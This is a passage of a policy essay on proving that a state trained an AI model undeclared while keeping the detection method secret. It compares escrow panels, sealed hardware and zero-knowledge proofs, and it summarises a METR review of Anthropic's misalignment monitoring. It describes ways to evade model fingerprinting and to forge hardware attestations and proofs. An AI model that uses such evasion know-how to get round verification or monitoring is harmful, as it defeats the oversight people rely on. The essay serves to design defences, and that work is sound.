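The panel should also check B's choices. B could secretly train a model from scratch, submit it as a descendant of a public model, and then complain of a false alarm. The panel should accept a model that B says descends from a public one only with training logs and saved weights, or make its own copy by following B's recipe.

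Finally, the pile must include some models that the method should flag. Otherwise, a method that clears every model would pass. Independently trained public models can serve this purpose. If the method flags 45 out of 50 of them, its true detection rate is probably between 78% and 97%.

### The laboratories that identify chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague has run blind tests of this kind since the 1990s. It relies on about two dozen designated laboratories in countries including the United States, Russia and China. Twice a year it sends laboratories samples of soil, water or other material to which chemists have added small amounts of relevant chemicals. The laboratories have 15 days to report what the samples contain. To be designated, a laboratory needs three A grades, or two As and a B, in its last three tests. A laboratory fails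 the test if it reports a relevant chemical that is not in the sample.

A laboratory that earns a grade of A in 80% of tests and a B in 10% would meet this standard only about 70% of the time. The OPCW's lists have regularly shown a few laboratories suspended after poor results, and those laboratories receive no real samples until their results improve. A forensic panel should be as strict with A's method, because passing one test does not show that the method still works two years later.

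When OPCW inspectors take samples, the inspected state can keep a portion of each one. At least two designated laboratories must analyse any sample that leaves the site, and the OPCW sends control samples along with the real ones. Model forensics has an advantage because every copy of an open-weight model is identical, so B cannot say that it received a different sample.

Accused states still dispute the results. After the former spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury in March 2018, the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. It did not name the chemical in its public summary, but gave the details to all member states, including Russia. Two days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found BZ, a different agent that incapacitates people. The OPCW's director-general replied that the organisation had put a precursor of BZ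 in a control sample to check the laboratories' work, and that the sample had nothing to do with Salisbury.

Lavrov had used a safeguard to argue against the finding. B could do the same if it learned that the method had flagged one of the panel's planted models. To prevent this, the panel should publish a commitment to its list of test models before the run and reveal the list with the verdict.

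Under the OPCW's procedure, the laboratories keep the samples and the identities of the controls confidential, but chemists everywhere know how to identify a nerve agent. A forensic panel using escrow, by contrast, would have to persuade states to accept a technique that their own specialists have never seen.

### A reviewer who saw withheld evidence

The nearest recent precedent in AI involves METR, an American non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced models. In August 2026 Anthropic completed a report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The public version left some material out. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's judgement of the internal version.

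Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This served the purpose of an escrow panel, because readers learned which way some of the hidden evidence pointed without seeing it.

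Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the report, so neither they nor their readers could tell whether it described Anthropic's records accurately and completely. Readers also had to trust the reviewers' interpretation of the missing examples. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but even an unused veto can matter, because a reviewer who hopes to publish may soften a criticism in advance. The public also does not see reviews that a company stops. A should have no veto over the panel's conclusions, only a right to ask the panel to remove details of the method.

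METR had much more access for its next study, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

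In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) assumed that METR's full case was stronger than the part it was allowed to make publicly. He was willing to accept the redactions if the alternative was no report, though he also wanted Congress to demand the full version. A reader who already finds the conclusion plausible can give METR this benefit of the doubt, but B's allies would be more likely to treat the redactions as a reason to reject the finding.

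Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, complains that AI companies rarely make structured claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or falsify. A forensic method is better suited to escrow because a panel can test a claim such as "this code flags fewer than 1% of innocent models", whereas METR had to weigh many kinds of evidence with no agreed way to combine them.

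The panel could also borrow an arrangement from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. A reviewer with both drafts can tell the public whether the redactions make the case look stronger or weaker than it is.

### Running the method inside sealed hardware

The panel might not need to read the code. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, which encrypts a program's memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. A would send its encrypted method to the chip, the panel would feed in the models, and only the scores would come out. The chip would also sign an attestation, a statement containing the hash of the program it ran. The panel could compare this with the hash of the program A deposited.

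The attestation shows that a genuine chip ran A's program and produced these scores, as long as the maker's signing keys are safe and nobody has tampered with the hardware. It does not show that the program is accurate or free of tricks. Sealing adds little running time, since large language models usually run less than 10% slower in this mode.

The main difficulty is trusting the chip. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they read the traffic between a processor and its memory, extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD systems, and forged attestations, which also undermined Nvidia's sealed mode. The attack needs physical access, which a government that hosts the machine has.

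Rival states also have political reasons to distrust such chips. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that only a handful of companies make them, and estimate that purpose-built verification hardware would take six to ten years to develop and install. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doubts that governments will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign states, let alone the vendors' home states.

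Cankaya proposes a system that doesn't need a chip both sides trust. It is designed for checking data centres, but the idea would also work for escrow. Each side supplies its own computer, both computers run the same calculation in a guarded room with no outside connection, and a simple device releases the answer only if their answers match. B can believe the result because its own machine produced it. A has to let its method onto B's machine, but the machine can send out only a result in an agreed format, and a single yes or no leaves almost no room to smuggle out a program. Guards can also wipe or destroy the machine afterwards.

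The two machines will sometimes give different results by accident. Cankaya warns that a stray error in a memory chip can look like cheating, and that a cheater can blame a malfunction. The two states would need to agree on a series of further checks that ends with a decision about whether it was an error or cheating.

### Proving a score without showing the method

A cryptographic proof can take the place of trust in a chip. In a zero-knowledge proof, someone shows that a statement is true without revealing why. For instance, they could prove that they know two numbers that add up to 5 without showing whether the numbers are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. For a program, the proof covers every step of the calculation, and anyone can check it without seeing the secret inputs.

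Suppose A has published the commitment c = H(r ‖ d), where d is its method and r is a random number. For a public model M with a score of s, A would prove this statement:

"I know r and d such that H(r ‖ d) = c, and the method d gives model M the score s."

This shows that A used the method it committed to and reported the score honestly, but not that the method is sound. A program that ignores its input and always reports undeclared training would also produce valid proofs.

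A could solve part of that problem by proving the scores of more models. After A published c, B and third states would choose 299 innocent models, and A would prove each model's score. If there were no false alarms, outsiders would have the same evidence about the error rate as a panel would give them, and only A would have seen the method. But A would know which model was B's, and nobody else would have checked the code for a rule aimed at B, so B would have less protection than with a panel.

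The cost has fallen fast. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, writing in June 2026, found that existing systems could handle models of up to about 13 billion weights. The fastest needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model of that size. In November Anthropic and several partners released FlashProve, which proves that a particular model wrote a particular answer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token:

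- The program that makes the proofs processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip, which works out at about nine seconds for a request of 1,024 tokens.
- The proof for such a request takes up about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds.
- Preparing the model takes about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests.
- Per chip, the work costs about 72 times as much as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load.

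At that speed, proving the answers to LLMPrint's 300 prompts would take at most about 50 minutes, even if every prompt were 1,024 tokens long. The method in *Training Leaves Traces* multiplies large tables of weights, but for a model the size of Llama-3-8B this takes only about as many operations as processing 1,000 tokens. Proofs for 300 test models are therefore probably feasible, although nobody has yet built a system that proves the output of a secret forensic method.

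If B's model is available only through B's servers, B could answer A's questions with another model. FlashProve would let B prove that the answers came from the model it had committed to, without releasing the weights. It would not stop B from recording A's probes. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help to verify limits on the pace of AI development.

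Proofs could also help with the weakest part of A's case, the amount of computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that a developer commit to its data, starting weights and design before training. During training, the developer would publish hashes of intermediate results while independent devices record the traffic between its machines. An auditor would then pick steps at random, and the developer would have to prove that it had carried them out as declared. They estimate this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, whereas Baker and colleagues put the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times. The lower estimate is for a system that has not been built, and its designers expect a working prototype to take about three years. The system could help an honest company clear itself, but it would not reveal an undeclared training run.

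### Google's secret quantum circuits

Researchers at Google have used a zero-knowledge proof to show that they held an attack without publishing it. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) describes finding a way to carry out quantum attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography with a tenth of the resources. No quantum computer is powerful enough to use the attack yet, but some people worried that publishing the details would help attackers more than defenders. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* argues, however, that unsupported claims about such attacks can also damage confidence in a currency. In March 2026 Google published a proof instead of the circuits, which are the lists of operations that a quantum computer would carry out.

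The secret input to the proof was a circuit. A public program ran it on 9,024 random inputs, checked each answer and counted the resources the circuit used. By the same arithmetic as in the blind test, 9,024 correct answers imply that its error rate is below about 0.03%. Google could generate as many random inputs as it needed, and they were typical of the problem the circuit has to solve. State A has no such supply of innocent models, so its proof would always be weaker.

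Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof of a better result, and Google's own checking software accepted it. The company's *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a fake circuit that appeared to need 8.3 million operations, where Google's needed 17 million. The fake circuit also appeared to use no Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive operations, where Google's best circuit used 2.1 million.

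The forgery exploited two mistakes in the public program. The program did not check that each operation had a valid code number, so certain invalid numbers made it carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. It also let an operation use the same quantum bit as input and output, which a real quantum computer cannot do. The proof was mathematically sound, but it proved that a faulty program had accepted the circuit. Google fixed the mistakes, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

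Trail of Bits could find the mistakes only because Google had published the program with good documentation. If A uses such a proof, it should also publish the software that generates and checks it, and pay outsiders to attack that software. Even careful developers cannot rule out a mismatch between a protocol and its code. According to Pogorelec, FlashProve's team verified its protocol with a proof assistant, but does not promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code match.

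The secret lasted about two months. André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, read the Google team's earlier papers, worked out the main ideas and published circuits with similar costs. Gidney now thinks Google should simply publish such work. He argues that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, makes the solution easier to find because they know it exists, and lets criminals and spies know whom to threaten.

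If A proves that an unpublished method catches models that pass every published test, evaders will start looking for the trace the method uses, and they may learn where to look from A's published research. A should treat secrecy as temporary and check what its scientists have already written before relying on such a proof.

### Leaks, hidden bias and deadlock

A human panel is easier to set up than a system of proofs, but its members may answer to governments that want the method. If each of seven members has a 3% chance per year of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 19% in the first year and 66% over five years. If only two members can read the code, these figures fall to 6% and 26%.

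A and B should therefore divide the work. B's nominees can choose test models, watch the computers and count the errors without seeing the code. Specialists from neutral countries can read the code in the guarded room but take no notes out. Cankaya suggests that inspection teams include people of diverse backgrounds who watch each other. The panel can also generate a fresh key for each case, so a leaked key is of limited use.

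Spies may also try to get in from outside. In April 2018, while the OPCW was dealing with the Salisbury case, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers who had parked a car next to its headquarters, with equipment inside for breaking into its wireless network. The officers had also planned a trip to the Swiss laboratory at Spiez.

People sometimes leak because they disagree with a conclusion. After the OPCW investigated a suspected chlorine attack in the Syrian city of Douma, internal documents by dissenting inspectors became public in 2019, and Russia and Syria used them to attack the OPCW's report. An independent inquiry found that two former staff members had breached confidentiality obligations. If panel members can publish a dissent that leaves out the secret details, they have less reason to leak, and third states have less reason to suspect a cover-up.

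Neutral specialists may overlook a hidden bias in the code, especially if the code is long. To check for one, a specialist can write a plain description of the method, and another who has not seen A's code can write a new program from it. If the two programs disagree about B's model but agree about the other models, the panel has found either a mistake or a trick. The panel can also fine-tune B's model in many small ways and score every version. The scores should change gradually, so if one tiny change moves the result from a clear accusation to a clear acquittal, the code may be reacting to something that identifies B.

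A's choice of cases can also introduce bias, so B should have the right to submit models from A's companies for examination by the same method.

The panel may never meet if B rejects every proposed member. The United States and Iran, which had broken off diplomatic relations, solved this problem in 1981 when they set up a tribunal for claims against each other. It had three judges from each side and three from other countries, and an outside authority could fill a seat when the two governments did not agree. In 1984 two of the Iranian judges physically attacked a Swedish colleague and hearings stopped for months, but Iran replaced the two and the tribunal went on to settle nearly 4,000 claims.

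A and B should therefore agree on a list of panel members and an appointing authority when they sign the agreement, before either has anyone to protect. They should also let the panel decide by majority. A joint UN-OPCW investigation into who had used chemical weapons in Syria ended in 2017 because Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council. The following year the OPCW's members, who have no veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify the users itself.

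## Choosing among the options for a given case

State A's choice depends mainly on how much disclosure would help evaders and how much more likely third states would be to believe a finding they can check. Researchers in computer security, economics and military strategy have studied similar choices. Their theories show which facts matter, and a simple calculation can then compare the options.

### Swire's model of secrecy

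In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), the law professor Peter Swire tries to reconcile the programmers' slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the military slogan that loose lips sink ships. He imagines a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser may fall into it once, but anyone who has seen the pit can walk around it and tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore works best against a first attack and worst when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn.

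**Repeated attempts.** An evader who has A's algorithm can test a model privately as often as it likes and release only a version that passes, so the release is not a first attack, even though each model is released only once. The security researcher Dave Aitel raised this kind of objection against Swire in *Re: Security & Obscurity* (2004), pointing out that people who look for flaws in a program usually run it on their own computers, where they can attack it without limit. Swire replied that some software runs only on other people's systems. In forensics, whether Aitel or Swire is right depends on whether A publishes its algorithm. If A keeps it secret, an evader can test a model only by releasing it and waiting to see whether A makes an accusation, and each failed attempt may bring sanctions.

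A secret key gives partial protection, because evaders can still practise with keys of their own. Such practice usually defeated LLMPrint but not TrFP.

**Learning.** Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which an intruder can pass many times without noticing. Testing downloaded weights is like using the camera, because B cannot tell that A has done it. B learns something when A makes an accusation, but little from A's silence, because A may be saving its findings. How much attackers learn is hard to estimate, and Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) warns that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed in a comment. A can measure part of this instead of guessing by having teams try to evade detection.

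**Sharing.** Hackers often publish their successes to build a reputation. A government that has beaten A's method has good reason not to, since that would reveal a violation. Academic researchers don't have this worry and regularly publish ways to remove fingerprints. The security experts Swire interviewed thought that knowledge of attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly, but he advises assuming that a determined and resourceful enemy knows every known flaw. A can therefore hope that small companies will be slow to learn a new trick, but it can't count on a rival government being slow too.

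Defenders can also change a hidden defense so that what attackers learned about it no longer helps them. In detecting undeclared training, this means changing the key, and Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* adds that using different keys in different places limits the damage when one becomes known.

In a later version of the model, Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The answers give four cases, each of which has a counterpart in forensics:

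| Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Swire's name for the case | Example in forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Much | Open source | A weight comparison that shuffling and rescaling cannot defeat |
| Much | Little | Military | An intercepted message about B's chips |
| Much | Much | Information sharing | A behavioural test that allies need but evaders could beat |
| Little | Little | Public domain | An old method that everyone already knows how to evade |

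The model is about security, so it leaves out the value of persuading third states. It also assumes that whoever decides is trying to improve security. Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates that motive from the wish to gain an advantage over competitors. For example, A might say it is protecting a method when it wants to keep others from running it on models from A's own companies.

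Officials may also favour secrecy out of habit. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous*, surveyed 186 American homeland security officials, and 67% said that the use of labels restricting unclassified information had increased since 2000. Five said it had decreased. Shapiro and Siegel object that officials tend to ask only whether information could help terrorists. Public reports on weak defences at nuclear power plants could have done so, but they also helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards. A should likewise estimate what it loses by withholding the methods.

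### The price of hiding a rule

Secrecy can even harm the party that keeps the secret. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a bank that uses a rule to decide who gets a loan. Applicants change details such as their number of credit cards if the change costs less than approval is worth to them. The bank expects this and makes its rule stricter. If it hides the rule, applicants have to guess it from decisions about other people.

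Let f be the bank's rule and g the applicants' guess. Let err(f, g) be the share of wrong decisions when the bank applies f and the applicants adjust to g. Then

price of opacity = err(f, g) − err(f, f)

If the price is positive, the bank makes more mistakes by hiding its rule than by publishing it.

For example, suppose applicants' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Those with a score of at least 0 would repay a loan, and everyone can raise their score by up to 2 points. The bank therefore sets its threshold at 2. If it publishes the threshold, all the good applicants can reach it but none of the bad ones can, so the bank makes no mistakes. If it hides the threshold and applicants guess 1.9, they stop just short, and the bank rejects every good applicant who started below 2, or about 48% of all applicants. A guess of 2.1 would do much less harm,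 because only the 4% with scores between 0 and 0.1 would give up when they could have reached the real threshold.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding the rule increases errors whenever it changes the decision for a share of applicants more than twice the published rule's error rate. Secrecy can only correct mistakes the published rule would have made, and any other decisions it changes become new mistakes. Above that threshold, the new mistakes outnumber the corrections.

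They also tested the idea on 20,222 loan requests from the lending website Prosper. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few earlier decisions, and still by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096.

This is not a general argument against secrecy. The bank's rule was designed to work when applicants know it, but evaders who know how LLMPrint works can usually beat it. Ghalme and colleagues also found an artificial population in which hiding the rule led to fewer mistakes.

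The result matters to A mainly because of innocent developers. A company that heavily retrains an old public model may produce a model that looks trained from scratch. If the company knows A's test, it can run the test before release and, if the test wrongly flags the model, keep the logs and saved weights that would clear the company. Otherwise it may learn of the problem only when A accuses it, after it has deleted the logs.

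### Revealing a capability to deter

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but has not yet told anyone about it. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) use the film to explain that a capability cannot deter a rival who does not know about it, but that some capabilities stop working once the rival understands them. They advise governments to ask whether they could replace the capability and how easily the rival could counter it.

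According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military command systems. The Americans had good reason to hide it, because it was valuable and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. In 1983, by contrast, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence radio. The recordings showed that Soviet leaders had lied about the incident. Disclosure was less risky in this case because the Americans had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their communications.

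Green and Long (2020) conclude in *Conceal or Reveal* that states in a long peacetime rivalry are more likely to reveal a capability if they can replace it and the rival may struggle to respond. Their main evidence is a case study of how the United States hunted Soviet submarines.

Evaders in forensics can often respond quickly because they only have to change software, so A's choice depends more on whether A can replace its detection method.

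A government can also reveal what a capability does without explaining how it works. Green and Long describe how the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft were effective while misleading it about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. In *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) agrees that there are options besides concealing and revealing. He also warns that a weapon may perform badly if secrecy prevents its users from practising with it.

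A could demonstrate its method by correctly sorting models that other states have prepared, as in the blind test an escrow panel would run. But it should not copy the deception, because if others caught A lying about how its method works, they would have less reason to believe its findings.

### A simple calculation

Let d be the chance that A detects a violating model, and let a be the chance that third states accept the finding. The chance that a violating model leads to an accepted finding is then d × a. The numbers below are illustrative.

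| Option | Detection (d) | Acceptance (a) | Accepted findings per violating model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Publication | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Escrow | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

Publication halves the chance of detection but makes acceptance 2.8 times as likely, so it beats secrecy. In general, publication wins if acceptance rises by a larger factor than detection falls:

a(published) / a(secret) > d(secret) / d(published)

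If third states already accept a quarter of A's secret findings, publication can at most quadruple the acceptance rate, since they cannot accept more than all of them. In that case, a method that would lose more than three quarters of its detection rate if A published it is better kept secret, however much third states value openness.

Escrow keeps the probability of detection at 0.8, so it is better than publication if third states accept more than 35% of the panel's findings. The same threshold applies to secrecy, so a government whose allies believe more than 35% of its findings from secret methods gains nothing by publishing those methods to convince them.

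Now suppose that one violating model appears at the start of each year for four years. Lasting secrecy gives 4 × 0.20 = 0.80 accepted findings, and immediate publication gives 4 × 0.28 = 1.12. If A publishes after two years, it can examine the first two models while evaders still know nothing about the method, and third states can later repeat the test on stored copies. Those two models have both the high detection rate and the high acceptance rate:

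2 × (0.8 × 0.7) + 2 × (0.4 × 0.7) = 1.68

By this calculation A should wait even longer, since publishing after four years would give 2.24. The result favors a longer wait because the calculation does not yet count the harm of acting late.

### Delay, leaks and deterrence

The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the second row, a finding loses half its value for each year A waits before announcing it. In the third, evaders have a 20% chance each year of obtaining a secret method in time to use it on that year's model, after which A detects only 40% of violating models. In the last, a published method deters half of all violations, and each deterred violation counts as much as an accepted finding.

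| Assumption | Lasting secrecy | Immediate publication | Publication after two years | Escrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these effects | 0.80 | 1.12 | 1.68 | 1.60 |
| Findings lose half their value each year | 0.80 | 1.12 | 0.98 | 1.60 |
| 20% chance of a leak each year | 0.64 | 1.12 | 1.52 | 1.27 |
| Publication deters half of violations | 0.80 | 2.56 | 2.40 | 1.60 |

Delay can reverse the ranking of the options. Immediate publication beats the two-year plan if findings lose more than about 38% of their value each year. If the panel works quickly, escrow avoids this loss and moves ahead of the two-year plan even when the yearly loss is small.

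The best time to publish follows from a short formula. If a finding keeps a share v of its value for each year of delay, A should extend the wait to T years only if

vᵀ > d(published) / d(secret)

With the numbers above, the right side is 0.5. If findings keep 80% of their value each year, A should wait three years, because 0.8³ is 0.51 and 0.8⁴ is 0.41. If they keep 70%, A should wait one year.

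The risk of a leak does not alone make immediate publication better than waiting two years. Even if the method leaked on the first day, the two-year plan would do as well as immediate publication, as long as delay did no harm. When delay does harm, the risk of a leak is a reason to publish earlier. With a 20% chance of a leak each year, waiting two years is worthwhile for A only if findings lose less than about 31% of their value each year.

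Deterrence favours immediate publication over the two-year plan only if a published method would stop more than about 39% of violations. That seems unlikely, since much heavier retesting reduced doping by only about 1.5 percentage points in the simulation of Olympic retesting. Evaders who know how to beat a published method may also fear it less than a secret one.

The calculation ignores innocent developers, which makes secrecy look better than it is. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, A's method flags 4 violators and about 10 innocent models. If third states accept a quarter of A's secret findings and cannot tell which are correct, they will accept an average of 1 correct accusation and 2.5 false ones. If publication halves detection but lets third states reject 90% of the false accusations, they would accept 1.4 correct accusations and 1 false one.

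### What A can measure and what it has to guess

Researchers have measured only the detection rates, and only for a few methods, tested with small models and modest budgets. The 0.8 and 0.4 in the calculation do not come from those tests.

The acceptance rates are guesses. The company disputes over Pangu and Solar show that outsiders use published evidence, but not how often such evidence would change a government's mind. A could get a rough estimate with a survey experiment. A would describe the same invented accusation to officials from several third states, tell some of them that they could repeat the test and others that they could not, and compare how many in each group believed the accusation. Even this would be weak evidence, because officials may behave differently when a real accusation affects their trade or alliances.

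The chance of a leak and the yearly loss of value are guesses too. A could estimate the yearly loss from how quickly developers stop using old models, although the knowledge a company gained from undeclared training may remain useful for longer. The estimate of deterrence is based on a simulation of athletes.

A does not need exact values, only to know which side of a threshold it is on. If officials think publication would make acceptance three to five times as likely, and tests show it would halve detection, they can agree that publication is better than secrecy without settling the exact number.

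### A keyed method

Whether A should publish a keyed method's algorithm depends on how well the secret key protects the method once evaders know the algorithm. Suppose A has an unpublished method whose detection rate would fall from 96.7% to 16.7% if evaders learned the algorithm, as LLMPrint's did. With the guessed acceptance rates of 25% for secret methods and 70% for published ones, A would get 0.967 × 0.25 = 0.24 accepted findings per violating model by keeping the algorithm secret and 0.167 × 0.7 = 0.12 by publishing it. Even if third states accepted every finding from the published method, A would get only 0.167, which is still fewer than with secrecy.

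Delaying publication is better than lasting secrecy here, but slow. If findings keep 70% of their value each year, the formula gives a delay of four years, during which A would expect about 1.2 accepted findings. Escrow would do better if third states accepted more than about 31% of the panel's findings. A should therefore try escrow first, and delay publication instead if B blocks the panel.

TrFP is a much better candidate for publication, because neither model in its developers' test escaped detection while the probes were secret. If that result is typical, A loses almost nothing by publishing the algorithm.

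Two models are too few to establish this, since the result is compatible with a true escape rate as high as 78%. With the guessed acceptance rates, publication beats secrecy if the method still catches more than about 36% of the models it caught before. A could show this at the usual 95% confidence level by testing three sufficiently different models, if none escaped. If findings keep 80% of their value each year, A would need 14 models without an escape to justify publishing at once rather than waiting a year. Either test is small compared with the consequences of a wrong decision, but the teams must be as skilled as the evaders A expects to face.

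### An unkeyed method that is easy to evade

A method without a key is harder to replace. Suppose A has a secret way of comparing weights that catches 80% of violating models now, but would catch only 10% if evaders knew about it. Publishing it would give 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 accepted findings per new violating model, compared with 0.20 if A kept it secret.

But A may already have findings about models it has stored, and publication cannot reduce detection for those. By publishing, A gains 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45 accepted findings for each finding it has already made and loses 0.20 − 0.07 = 0.13 for each future violating model. One existing finding therefore justifies publication if A expects no more than three further violating models before it would have to replace the method anyway. If A expects 20, it needs about six existing findings.

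A should therefore examine every model it has stored before deciding. If it finds nothing, it should keep the method secret or place it in escrow.

Publishing can be the better choice if evaders are likely to beat the method without knowing about it, for instance by shuffling or rescaling the weights as a precaution. If the secret method catches only 20% of such evaders' models, and publication lowers this to 10%, publishing is better because it makes acceptance 2.8 times as likely and only halves detection.

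### A method that reveals an intelligence source

If A's best evidence of the amount of computation is an intercepted message about the company's chips, the hard choice in its dispute with B is whether to publish that message.

Suppose there is one violating training run a year, continued interception would give A an 80% chance of detecting it, and B would stop using the channel as soon as A published the message. If publication raised the chance that the present finding is accepted from 0.25 to 0.7, A would gain an expected 0.45 accepted findings once but lose 0.20 (0.8 × 0.25) every year. A should then keep the source secret if it expects the source to last more than about two and a quarter years.

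Even this calculation makes publication look too attractive. Third states cannot repeat an interception the way they can rerun a test on stored weights, and B can say that A forged the message. If publication raised acceptance only to 0.4, A would gain 0.15, less than the source is worth in one year. The source may also supply intelligence on other subjects, and if it is a person, exposure could lead to that person's death. That loss cannot sensibly be measured in accepted findings, so A should rule out exposing such a source rather than include it in the calculation.

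Unlike with released weights, waiting does not solve the problem here. A message may be safe to publish once B has replaced its communications system, but a human source may remain in danger for decades.

A should therefore normally keep the message secret and use the weight comparison to justify a request for the company's records. Under Green and Long's questions, the exception is when A has several other ways to learn about B's chips and B would need years to change its communications. A can then reasonably publish, as the United States did after the loss of the Korean airliner.
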